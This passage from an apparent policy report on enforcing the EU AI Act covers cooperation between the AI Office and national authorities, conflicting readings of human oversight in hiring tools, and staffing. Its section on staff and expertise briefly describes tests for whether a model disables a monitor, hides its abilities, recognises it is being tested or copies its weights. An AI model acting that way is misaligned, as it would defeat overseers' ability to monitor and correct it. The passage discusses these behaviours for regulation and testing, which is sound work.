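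National authorities already have the same discretion when they answer each other's requests. But two product inspectorates usually know the same kind of product, while the AI Office may know little about recruitment. The authority can best protect itself by making a precise request. It could ask for every test of whether the model follows a user's corrections, and ask again if the reply lacks detail.

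The AI Office's freedom to decline a case is a more serious problem. Some freedom is sensible, because a minor complaint about a hiring tool should not displace an investigation into loss of control. The Office must take utmost account of the request and give reasons if it refuses, which makes a careless refusal harder, and the Spanish authority could raise the matter at the AI Board. Spain could perhaps also go to the Court of Justice, but EU courts generally give the Commission wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

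If the AI Office declines to act against a tool whose provider also made the underlying model, no national authority can act against the provider instead. A refusal to supply information under Article 75(3) is less serious, since the national authority can still ban an independent firm's tool based on its own tests.

The incident-reporting rule can leave out the country where the harm occurred. If the model company has its EU base in Ireland, the Irish authority is told about an incident in Spain. It also receives the copies of information requests and the advance notice of inspections.

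The Spanish authority can ask the Irish one for information, in addition to relying on the supermarket's own report. Complaints may also help. PPC Land reports that people who use the AI Office's complaint tool must state where the incident occurred, and that the Office may refer their complaint to a national authority with their consent.

These sources fail if nobody in Spain notices the problem. Recruiters may never check whether the candidates they restored are on the final list, and the candidates cannot see the list. The provider's report might then be the only warning. The Act does not forbid the AI Office from sharing the relevant information with Spain, subject to confidentiality, and doing so routinely would be sensible.

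Confidentiality may also prevent the Spanish authority from explaining an order that rests on the model company's secret test results. The Act lets the AI Office give a national authority secret information about a model, as long as the authority protects it. But an order against the software firm must state its exact grounds, and the firm is a customer of the model company and perhaps a competitor.

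It can avoid this by using the secret results to decide what to test and then basing the order on its own tests. That works for the shortlist fault, which inspectors can reproduce in an afternoon, but less well for a fault that appears once in 10,000 cases.

When one company provides both an AI tool and its underlying model, the AI Office must leave confidential information out of its progress reports to national authorities. Confidentiality also helps the authorities and the AI Office cooperate. A company under investigation has no right to see their correspondence, so inspectors can write frankly about its excuses.

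Findings about a provider and a deployer may also conflict. Suppose the Spanish authority fines the supermarket because its recruiters never checked whether restored candidates were on the final list. If the AI Office then finds that the model company's tool did not let recruiters see that list, the supermarket will have paid a fine for omitting a check they could not make.

The Act requires the two authorities to cooperate, but Article 75 does not make either authority's finding binding on the other. The three-month objection procedure doesn't help, because it covers national measures against a system, not a fine for one employer. The Spanish authority could wait for the AI Office's conclusions before imposing a fine, although this might take much longer than four months. Otherwise the supermarket would have to challenge the fine in a Spanish court, which could ask the Court of Justice how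 to interpret the Act.

### What officials have said about coordination

Officials expected difficulties even before the AI Omnibus added the new requests. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that they considered single points of contact and stronger EU-level coordination key, but acknowledged that there was no quick solution.

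Part of the difficulty is that governments can organise supervision as they like. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the work is spread across data protection authorities, telecoms regulators, cybersecurity agencies and other bodies. It quotes Stavros Tsiakkouris, an official in Cyprus's digital policy ministry: "The institutional structures vary in each country, and we need to respect them."

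These remarks were mainly about coordination among national regulators, but they also matter for requests to the AI Office. The four months under Article 75(2a) start only when the Office receives the request, so a slow single point of contact can delay the whole case. In April 2026, the European Commission listed a contact for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those, including Spain's, still awaited final adoption. More countries have probably named one since. An authority in a country without a contact could instead use the looser request in Article 75a, but the AI Office would then have no deadline to meet.

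## Can authorities disagree about what adequate human oversight is?

Two authorities could examine the same hiring tool and the same recruiter, reach opposite conclusions about whether human oversight is adequate, and each support its conclusion with the text of the Act. This is still a prediction, because nobody can enforce Article 14 before December 2027 and no authority has decided a case under it. But courts and authorities have already disagreed about a similar question in data protection law.

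### Where the text leaves room

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it contains no measure of effectiveness. One authority could ask whether recruiters have the means to catch mistakes, and another whether they actually catch them. The phrase "can be effectively overseen", in the text published by Osborne Clarke, supports both readings, since "can" suggests that having the means is enough and "effectively" suggests that results count.

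Oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". For a hiring tool, these factors can call for different levels of oversight. A wrong rejection can deprive someone of a job, which calls for strong measures, but lighter ones fit a tool that only makes recommendations. The context may be an office where one person handles hundreds of applications a day. Article 14 does not rank the three factors.

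Article 26 leaves similar room on the employer's side. A one-hour video and a two-day course, for example, are both training.

The lawmakers set a precise rule for facial recognition, requiring two people to confirm a match. They set no such number for hiring, so they presumably meant to leave the judgement to the authorities.

### One recruiter, two findings

Suppose a supermarket chain uses the same tool in Germany and Spain. In each country, a recruiter handles 300 applicants a day. The tool ranks each applicant and recommends an invitation or a rejection, and the recruiter approves the ranking with a click. A working day of seven and a half hours leaves 90 seconds per applicant. Over 120 working days, each recruiter sees 36,000 rankings and changes 12.

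Both recruiters have taken a two-day course and may change any ranking without giving a reason. The screen shows the reasons for each score and a warning about relying too much on the tool.

The German authority finds no breach. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the tool and requires that overseers "are enabled" to do five things, all of which the recruiter can do. The provider has to help recruiters stay aware of automation bias, not eliminate it, and the warning does that. The employer has provided training and authority, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its staff. A good tool needs few corrections, so the 12 changes do not prove that anything is wrong.

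The Spanish authority finds a breach. It reasons that oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to people's rights, and a check that changes one ranking in 3,000 can hardly do that unless the tool is almost always right. Article 14 also warns of automation bias in tools that make recommendations, as this one does. Because the provider has to collect data on how its tool performs after sale, it could have noticed that recruiters approve nearly everything and redesigned the screen so that they record their own view before they see the score. The employer gives recruiters too little support, since they have only 90 seconds per applicant.

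Both findings are weak because they don't account for the tool's error rate. If the tool ranks one applicant in 3,000 wrongly, the 36,000 rankings contain 12 errors, and the recruiter may have caught them all. If it ranks one in 50 wrongly, they contain 720 errors, and the recruiter caught 12 at most. The German authority should not have cleared the tool without asking for the error rate, and the Spanish authority would struggle to defend a fine based only on the number of changes.

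A test with planted errors would supply much of the missing evidence and would probably bring the two authorities closer to agreement. They could still disagree about how many errors a recruiter has to catch, because the Act sets no minimum. If recruiters caught 60 per cent, one authority might call their oversight effective and the other might not.

The authorities could also agree that the oversight is poor but disagree about who is at fault. One might use Article 26 to order the employer to reduce the recruiter's workload, while the other uses Article 14 to order the provider to change the screen. Only the second order would help applicants at other companies that use the tool.

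### Disagreements under data protection law

The closest existing rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Organisations have therefore often argued that a human was involved in the decision, and courts have had to judge whether that involvement was real.

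In the Netherlands, Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's employees had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic.

An Austrian case is even closer to the hiring example. The public employment service planned to use an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, though its counsellors could change the group. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but a federal court lifted the ban later that year, reasoning that the counsellors made the final decision. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment, holding that the case depended on how far the algorithm's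 result determined what the counsellors did.

Two weeks earlier, the Court of Justice had decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a ranking that a recruiter almost always follows could count as an automated decision today, even though the recruiter clicks to approve it.

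These cases are fairly good evidence that the same facts can support two readings of human involvement. By early 2018, Europe's data protection authorities had agreed on guidelines requiring the involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch and Austrian disputes arose anyway. Common guidelines written in general terms may therefore do little to prevent disagreement about Article 14.

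The Dutch and Austrian disagreements are limited evidence because each arose within one country, where a higher court could resolve it. Article 22 also applies a yes-or-no test, whether the decision was solely automated. Article 14 lists five specific abilities, so authorities should find it easier to agree that a tool without any override function fails than to agree on how well oversight has to work, which is a matter of degree.

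### How the AI Office might read Article 14

The AI Office will apply Article 14 to systems built on a model from the same provider, while judging the models themselves largely by the Code of Practice. It could then apply the Code's idea of control, which is about directing and shutting down a model, to a system such as a hiring tool.

This could make the Office stricter than a national authority. An official used to testing models that may deceive their testers might ask for measured results from real recruiters, and for evidence that the reasons shown on the screen actually produced the score. A national authority might accept a training certificate and a working override button.

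It could also make the Office more lenient. An official who mainly worries about models that resist people may see no problem with a tool that obeys every correction and stops when told to, even if the recruiter using it has only 90 seconds per applicant. The Code's section on loss of control was not written to cover that situation.

The legal arguments favour keeping the two ideas separate. Article 14 has the same wording whoever enforces it. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, while the Office also supervises hiring tools that small firms build on modest models of their own. A model developer could reasonably complain if the Office demanded expensive experiments from it while a national authority accepted a checklist from a competitor.

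Following the Code gives a company no formal protection under Article 14 either. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The Office will probably keep the legal tests separate but reuse some of its testing methods, which would be reasonable. Outsiders should be able to check whether it does, because the Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments, including the company's name and the main content. National authorities could then consult a reasoned interpretation of Article 14, although a decision against one company would not bind them in their own cases.

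### What could produce a common reading

Several mechanisms, some more binding than others, could narrow the differences, but none yet fully resolves the recruiter's case.

| Device | Legal effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard on human oversight | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance | In draft |
| Commission guidelines on the high-risk requirements | Not binding | Announced in May 2026 |
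| Opinions of the AI Board | Not binding | The Board last met on 18 November |
| Commission decision on a disputed national ban | Binding on member states | Not available for oversight cases until the duties apply |
| Ruling by the Court of Justice | Binding interpretation | None on Article 14 |

#### Standards

The standard could settle the most detail. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing it. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October.

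The contents list that DIN published covers several points on which the German and Spanish authorities disagreed, with sections on overload, the time available to react, and testing for automation bias. It also separates three kinds of oversight: reviewing outputs afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously. If the final standard requires providers to test for automation bias, an on-screen warning will look much less adequate. But if the standard sets no pass mark for the test, authorities could still disagree about the result.

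A provider does not have to use the standard, but if it does, an authority that wants to find a breach has to rebut the presumption that the provider complies. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to Articles 9 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. The presumption therefore applies to the provider's duty under Article 14 but not to the employer's duty under Article 26. However good the standard is, authorities could still disagree about whether an employer that allows 90 seconds per applicant provides enough support.

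The quality management standard is the only precedent for how long the human oversight standard might take. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the public enquiry on the quality management standard would begin within weeks. The finished standard took effect under the Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At the same pace, the human oversight standard would be ready around August 2027, which would leave providers only four months to redesign their tools before the duties apply.

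CEN-CENELEC also allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with comments only in the next version of the standard. If the oversight draft skips the vote, a critic who noticed in September 2026 that it had no pass mark might have to wait years for one.

Access to the process is another concern, as DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft even though it may come to define what the law means in practice. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in the EU institutions but cannot order the Commission to make changes.

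The Commission is also drafting interim guidance for 2027 in case the standards are late, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The Act allows the Commission to adopt a stronger substitute, called common specifications. These are technical requirements that create the same presumption as a standard.

#### Guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) will not help with the recruiter's case, because they deal only with whether a system is high-risk. According to the draft, further guidelines will cover the requirements themselves and the duties of providers and deployers.

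Past delays suggest these may take a while. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported. It then planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

The guidelines are not binding, and according to the draft, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them. On classification, Article 80 requires an authority to use the Commission's guidelines when it checks a provider's claim that its tool is not high-risk, but Article 14, which covers human oversight, contains no such requirement. An authority would need good reasons to depart from future guidelines on human oversight, but doing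 so would not in itself break the law.

#### The AI Board

The AI Board can issue opinions on standards, guidelines and the consistent application of the Act. It also has a standing subgroup where market surveillance authorities compare their work. The AI Office has no vote at the Board's meetings, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, so it has some influence over which differences the members discuss.

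Neither the Board nor the subgroup can overrule an authority. Their influence depends on officials learning about each other's cases and adopting similar habits. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that this can work, because when governments give tasks to agencies instead of ministries, the agencies tend to form ties with their EU-level counterparts and apply EU rules more uniformly. However, Bertuzzi reported that the wide differences in national supervision create a risk of inconsistency.

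Before any real case exists, the subgroup could send the recruiter's file to all 27 countries, ask each for a finding and discuss the differences. This would take very little effort and would show whether the predicted disagreement is real.

On 18 November the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term. Uuk expects the first meeting under those rules in early March 2027.

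### When one country bans a tool and another objects

Articles 79 to 81 contain the only procedure in the Act that can force national authorities to accept a common answer.

Suppose the Spanish authority orders an independent software firm to change the screen so that recruiters record their own view first. If the firm complies, it must make the change across the EU, so German recruiters get the new screen too, even though the German authority saw nothing wrong with the old one. Because the firm complied, there is no ban to object to, and the stricter reading applies without anyone at EU level examining it.

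If the firm refuses and Spain notifies a ban to the Commission and the other countries, these deadlines apply. They are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits outright:

| Step | Poor human oversight | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries or the Commission object | Within 3 months of the notification | Within 30 days |
| The Commission decides whether the ban is justified | Within 6 months of the notification | Within 60 days |

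If Germany objects on the last day, the Commission has about three months left to consult Spain and the firm and evaluate the ban. If it finds the ban justified, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise, Spain must lift the ban. The Commission can also conclude that a faulty standard caused the problem and start a separate procedure against the standard.

An overly strict authority is easier to correct through this procedure than an overly lenient one. If the German authority examines the tool and does nothing, it adopts no measure that Spain could object to. Spain can bring the question to the Commission only by taking its own action against the tool and waiting for an objection. If every authority takes the lenient view, the question never reaches the Commission through this procedure.

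The Commission will decide cases about a rule that it also enforces through the AI Office. This should help consistency, because the Commission can apply the same reading of Article 14 to independent firms and model companies. However, national authorities have no matching right to object when the AI Office acts, or declines to act, against a model company's tool.

Articles 80 and 82 cover related disagreements. Under Article 80, the same objection procedure applies if a provider claims that its tool is not high-risk, an authority finds otherwise, and the provider refuses to correct it. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The German authority could therefore accept that the screen satisfies Article 14 and still require the firm to reduce a proven risk of discrimination. The Commission would review that measure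 too, but Article 82 sets no deadline for its decision.

### Two routes to court

A company that disagrees with a national authority's decision can challenge it in that country's courts. The software firm would challenge the Spanish ban in Spain, and an employer fined in Germany would go to a German court. If the meaning of "effectively" is unclear, the national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, and a court of last instance normally has to. The national court then applies that interpretation to the recruiter and the tool.

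A company that wants to challenge an AI Office decision goes directly to the EU courts, because the Office's decisions are the Commission's and national courts cannot annul them. The company normally has two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

Both routes can end at the Court of Justice, so the EU has one final interpreter of Article 14, but one route may produce more useful answers than the other. In a reference, a national court asks the Court what the law means. In a challenge to the AI Office, the EU courts decide questions of law for themselves but usually allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments. They might uphold its finding that the recruiter's oversight was poor without saying how good it needed to be.

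Companies may also litigate to gain time rather than to clarify the law. Novelli and colleagues expect model developers to contest their classification as providers of models with systemic risk, and warn that those with enough money could use the courts to delay stricter duties. A provider facing an expensive redesign of its hiring tool could likewise seek delay by disputing the meaning of "effectively", since the term is so open.

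An answer may take years, as it did in the SCHUFA case. A German court referred that case to the Court of Justice in October 2021, and the ruling came in December 2023, five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. If the first ruling on Article 14 took as long, it would come in mid-2033. Until then, a German court could uphold the finding that the recruiter's oversight is adequate while a Spanish court upheld the finding that it is not, and neither would have to follow the other.

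## Do the AI Office and the national authorities have the staff and expertise?

The AI Office probably has enough people to question the developers of the most advanced models, but too few to regularly test the models itself. National authorities vary widely. Spain has an agency dedicated to AI, while Latvia's single point of contact is its consumer protection body. The AI Office needs model testers now, while the national authorities have until December 2027 to prepare for the human oversight duties.

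### What the work demands

To find out whether a model would evade monitoring, the AI Office's testers would need access to the model, ideally including a version with few safeguards, and enough computing power to run it many times. They could build simulated workplaces in which the model has a task, some tools and an opportunity to switch off a monitor. Running the model 200 times in each of 50 such settings would produce 10,000 records of its behaviour. Software could pick out the suspicious ones, but if it flagged 5 per cent and each took 20 minutes to read, one person working full-time would need more than four weeks to read them.

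Interpreting the results takes rarer skills, because a model that never tampered with the monitor may be safe or may have recognised that it was being tested. Christoph thinks independent evaluators who can assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff.

Checking human oversight takes different knowledge. In a hospital that uses software to flag urgent scans, an inspector needs to know how radiologists work on a night shift, how often the software raises false alarms, and whether a doctor who disagrees with it can move a scan up the queue. In a personnel department, the inspector might plant errors in the software's output to see whether recruiters catch them. The relevant field is human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and its methods are already used in aviation and medicine.

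National authorities' checks on employers need less computing power than the AI Office's work, but many more visits. If two inspectors need three weeks for each employer, including preparation and the report, an authority with ten inspectors can check about 75 employers a year. So the AI Office needs a fairly small number of very scarce specialists, while national authorities need more people with more common skills to cover many kinds of workplace.

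### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* before the Office gained its powers. About half work on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units have 71 people combined. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, examines how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models.

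Counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. The figure in Virkkunen's reply was more than 40, and Stan reported 36 in July 2026. The New York Times counted about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Vacancies and departures could explain the differences.

Those 40 or so people cover every systemic risk. If the unit divided them evenly among the four main risks in the Code of Practice, about ten would work on loss of control. Virkkunen says most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experience is useful for judging whether a model could break out of a test environment or copy its own weights, but less useful for judging whether a model hides its abilities.

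The Office has grown considerably. In early 2025 it had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act, according to European Business Review. It has since passed its original target of about 100. The Commission gave member states that figure in 2024 and said 20 of the staff would be transferred from within the Commission, Euronews (2024) reported. But the Commission set the target before the AI Omnibus gave the Office responsibility for chatbots, hiring tools and other same-provider systems.

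In a recruitment notice, the European Commission (2026) estimated that about 40 contract posts for enforcing the Act would become available in 2027. Fortune (2026) reports an expansion of 38 people, probably referring to the same posts. The posts are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will be able to test a model.

The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment for these posts, depending partly on negotiations over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. The current budget ends in December 2027, the same month the oversight duties start to apply.

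For now, the safety unit seems large enough to read what companies send it. If ten developers each updated one Model Report twice a year, the unit would receive 20 reports a year, or one for every two members of staff. It could also handle some incident reports and requests for information, such as those the AI Office sent in August. Testing even a few models in depth would take up much of the unit's time, because testers might have to start again with each new version.

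Working methods are part of the problem, as well as headcount. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission's methods as unsuited to such a fast-changing field. If the Office needed months to approve a test of a model that its developer replaces twice a year, forty more staff would not help much.

### Money and outside help

The Commission told member states in 2024 that the EU's 2021–2027 budget contained no additional financing for the AI Office. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, using figures from the think tank Center for Future Generations.

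The Office can contract out some of the testing. In summer 2025 it opened a €9 million tender for technical support in assessing and monitoring systemic risks, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, €9 million would pay for 20 specialists for three years. This would enlarge the safety unit by half, although the specialists would also have to cover risks other than loss of control.

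Contractors can build and run tests, but officials still have to decide what to test, spot weak work and defend the findings in court. If the Office lacks the expertise to judge a contractor's evaluation, it is not much better off than if it relied on a developer's evaluation that it could not judge.

The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor in Oxford's computer science department. The European Commission says he will support the Office's scientific work on models, including testing and evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. This access is useful, but a company that offers it voluntarily can usually set the terms.

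### The call for 160 staff

The best-known staffing target comes from the think tank Pour Demain. According to Christoph, its report found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He does not explain how Pour Demain calculated the figure. In September 2026, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* reported that eight safety think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission in an open letter for the same number.

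The target is for model supervision, so it should be compared with the 40 or so people in the safety unit, not the 140 in the whole Office. Meeting it would mean roughly quadrupling the unit. Even if all the 2027 recruits joined the safety unit, which is unlikely, it would have about 80 people, half the target. Transformer also mentions 160, but as a possible size for the entire Office, and suggests that even this may be too small.

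Without the calculation it is hard to say whether 160 is right. One rough comparison is with the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and had more than 150 staff in early 2025, according to European Business Review. Pour Demain is asking the EU to reach about that size in 2030, five years later, which seems modest for an authority that also has to enforce a law.

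The British institute started with £100 million, almost two and a half times the AI Office's funding. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could act like "great startups within government" because it had escaped much of the usual bureaucracy. The AI Office is part of a Commission department and follows the EU's staff rules, under which contract staff normally have to be EU citizens. That excludes many people who test models in London and San Francisco. Transformer found from LinkedIn profiles that at least two AI Office staff had moved to the British institute in 2025.

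The comparison has limits, because the British institute does a lot of research that the EU can read instead of repeating, and it cannot fine developers or force them to hand over models. The two can also share methods. The EU and the United Kingdom both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Christoph describes as developing common approaches to evaluation. A good test for deception works equally well for both, as long as developers cannot train on it.

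### How many national authorities there are

Estimates of how many national authorities will enforce the Act differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies with responsibilities under the Act across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Of these, 41 are market surveillance authorities. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a figure about fifty times as high.

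CMS counted the authorities that check regulated products, because they will also check the AI in those products. Its examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. CMS's count is probably too high, since its 38 product categories include tobacco and textile labels, which the laws in Annex I do not cover. But the database's count of 41 looks too low, since Ireland alone has designated 15 sector authorities, according to the compliance firm Standard Intelligence. The database may record mainly the leading bodies in each country.

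The smaller number is more useful for judging whether there are enough staff to enforce human oversight in hiring, lending or education. Most of the product inspectors will have no high-risk duties to enforce until August 2028.

Countries have made progress in naming single points of contact, at least formally. The Commission's list named contacts for eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, as Marcelin noted, and still eight in April. France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands were among the 19 with blank entries. By September, Cabas Arráiz classed only Bulgaria and Iceland as having no defined structure. Some authorities in the database were missing from the Commission's lists, which lag behind national decisions. Most of the 19 countries have therefore probably chosen an authority by now.

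Many member states were late in setting up their authorities, and this affects staffing. One week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 13 member states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The study attributes the delays to disputes over who should get which powers, slow legislation and domestic politics. In France the dispute reportedly lasted months, and in Germany an early election held up the work. Without a legal mandate, an authority can hardly ask for the budget it needs to recruit inspectors.

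### Four national designs

Two thirds of the 30 countries in Cabas Arráiz's database spread enforcement across existing regulators, with one body to coordinate them. About a quarter concentrate it in one main authority. The table gives four examples of how different the results can be.

| Country | Main authority | Other bodies | Likely supervisor of an independent firm's hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
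| Spain | AESIA, a specialised AI agency | Other authorities for the remaining high-risk areas | AESIA |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy | Many sector authorities | Federal Network Agency |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | The central bank and the securities and insurance regulators | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Ireland | None, but the enterprise minister is the contact point | 15 sector authorities | One of the 15 |

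The Spanish and German entries follow the draft laws that CMS describes, so the details may have changed.

Spain created AESIA by royal decree in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. Spain's draft law gives it the first five areas of Annex III, which include employment, along with most of the bans and the transparency rules. AESIA can therefore build one team that knows hiring tools, exam software and credit scoring. It has also dealt with developers through a national sandbox. Its weakness is that it has to learn how each of the workplaces that use these tools operates.

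Ireland divides enforcement among 15 authorities. A health regulator already knows how hospitals work and can add questions about AI to its normal inspections. But if each authority hired three AI specialists, Ireland would need 45, and some would have little to do. If the authorities shared a team of ten, they would get more experienced people for less money, provided they could agree on whose cases came first.

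Italy's choice, a cybersecurity agency, fits the oversight duties least well. Such an agency can check whether someone can tamper with a hiring tool, but this has little to do with whether recruiters question the tool's rankings. Germany's network agency has long experience of regulating large companies, but not of inspecting personnel departments. Both agencies could make up for this by working with labour inspectors and equality bodies. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system. CMS counts 208 such bodies across the EU.

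### What Article 70(3) requires

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires member states to give their national authorities adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. Each authority must have enough permanently available staff who together have an in-depth understanding of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Member states must review these needs every year.

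The list omits knowledge of how people use automated advice. A country could hire an engineer, a data protection lawyer and a security specialist, meet most of the paragraph's requirements, and still have nobody who knows how to test for automation bias. Experts on health and safety risks may fill the gap, because some of them study how workers respond to alarms and time pressure.

The Act does not set a number for "adequate" either. Member states had to report their authorities' financial and human resources to the Commission by August 2025 and must do so every two years (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the oversight duties apply, which leaves too little time to recruit and train people if the reports reveal a shortage. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board,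 but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily compare staffing across countries.

National authorities may be short of staff and expertise. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to technology companies that pay better. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, he added that richer countries might hesitate to act against AI companies in which they were investing. His remarks are an insider's impressions, without supporting figures. The Commission's August warning about national resources suggests it shares some of the concern.

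CMS also doubts that most authorities could understand an AI system's source code, though they will rarely need the code to check human oversight.

### Ways to share expertise

The Act gives authorities that lack specialists several sources of help. The most important is the scientific panel. The Commission chooses its 60 members for their expertise and independence from AI providers, and they serve renewable two-year terms.

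The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. If panel members need information from the provider, they can ask the Commission to request it. The panel might therefore notice a loss-of-control danger that the Office's own staff have missed.

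The panel can also support national authorities. Each request the AI Office accepts occupies three experts, so the panel's 60 members could handle 20 requests at once if they did nothing else. The actual number will be much lower, because members have other jobs and also advise the AI Office. Member states may have to pay for the help, which deters the authorities that can least afford their own experts.

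The selection rules favour geographical balance. The panel must include between one and three nationals of each member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and at most a fifth of its members may come from other countries. Giving each of these 30 countries a member takes 30 places, and no more than 12 places can go to British, American and other outside experts. This helps national authorities, which may want an expert who speaks their language, but it is less helpful for work on frontier models because much of the experience in testing them is outside the EU.

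The panel was also slow to start. The rules establishing it applied from August 2025, but it first met only around the time the AI Office gained its powers a year later.

Article 84 also requires the Commission to designate Union testing support structures, which can test AI systems for national authorities and give them independent technical advice. Such a laboratory could develop a standard experiment for hiring tools and run it for countries that have no testers, but it could not easily show how a particular employer's recruiters behave when they are busy.

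Companies can cover some of the costs of enforcement. Under Regulation 2019/1020, member states may let their authorities recover the costs of a case, including testing, from a company whose product breaks the rules. But the authority gets the money only after proving a breach, so it has to pay its inspectors in the meantime. The Commission charges very large platforms an annual fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no such fee for model developers.

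Authorities can also spread knowledge by lending each other staff. A Spanish inspector who spends a year in the safety unit, for example, returns home knowing how models fail. But secondment does not create new specialists, and a small country with only one would be reluctant to send that person to Brussels.

### What is realistic by December 2027

If the Commission fills all the advertised posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027. With contractors and the scientific panel, they could probably carry out a few thorough evaluations a year. That would let the AI Office check a sample of developers' claims about loss of control, which may be enough to discourage careless or dishonest reports. The office still could not test every leading model continuously, and if recruitment is delayed, it might not manage even those few evaluations.

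The AI Office will need human factors researchers for the systems it supervises, but the published job profiles do not mention them. A technology specialist may be excellent at testing models but have no experience of observing recruiters at work. The Office could recruit a few human factors researchers under the technology specialist profile or borrow them from national authorities.

The national gap is wider, but part of it is easier to close. The authorities could develop one planted-error test for hiring tools, with instructions and sample CVs. A few researchers could probably produce a usable version within six months, and the AI Board's subgroup could distribute it to all 27 countries. Each country would then have to adapt the CVs to its own language, schools and job titles, which requires local knowledge more than AI expertise.

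Visits are harder to share. An authority with three inspectors in December 2027 will have to choose its cases, and will probably start with complaints and serious incidents. AI Founders expects the AI Office to work the same way while its staff is small. This approach misses failures that nobody reports. Poor oversight of a hiring tool often goes unreported because rejected candidates seldom learn whether a recruiter looked at their application.

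## Should more enforcement move to the AI Office?

There is a case for the AI Office to take over enforcement for some more providers, but little case for it to do so for employers and other deployers. The AI Omnibus has already made the Office responsible for most of the products that model developers build on their own models, where the arguments for central enforcement are strongest. Parliament and the Council mainly disagreed about what should happen if the Office has the sole right to act but doesn't.

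### The negotiations over Article 75

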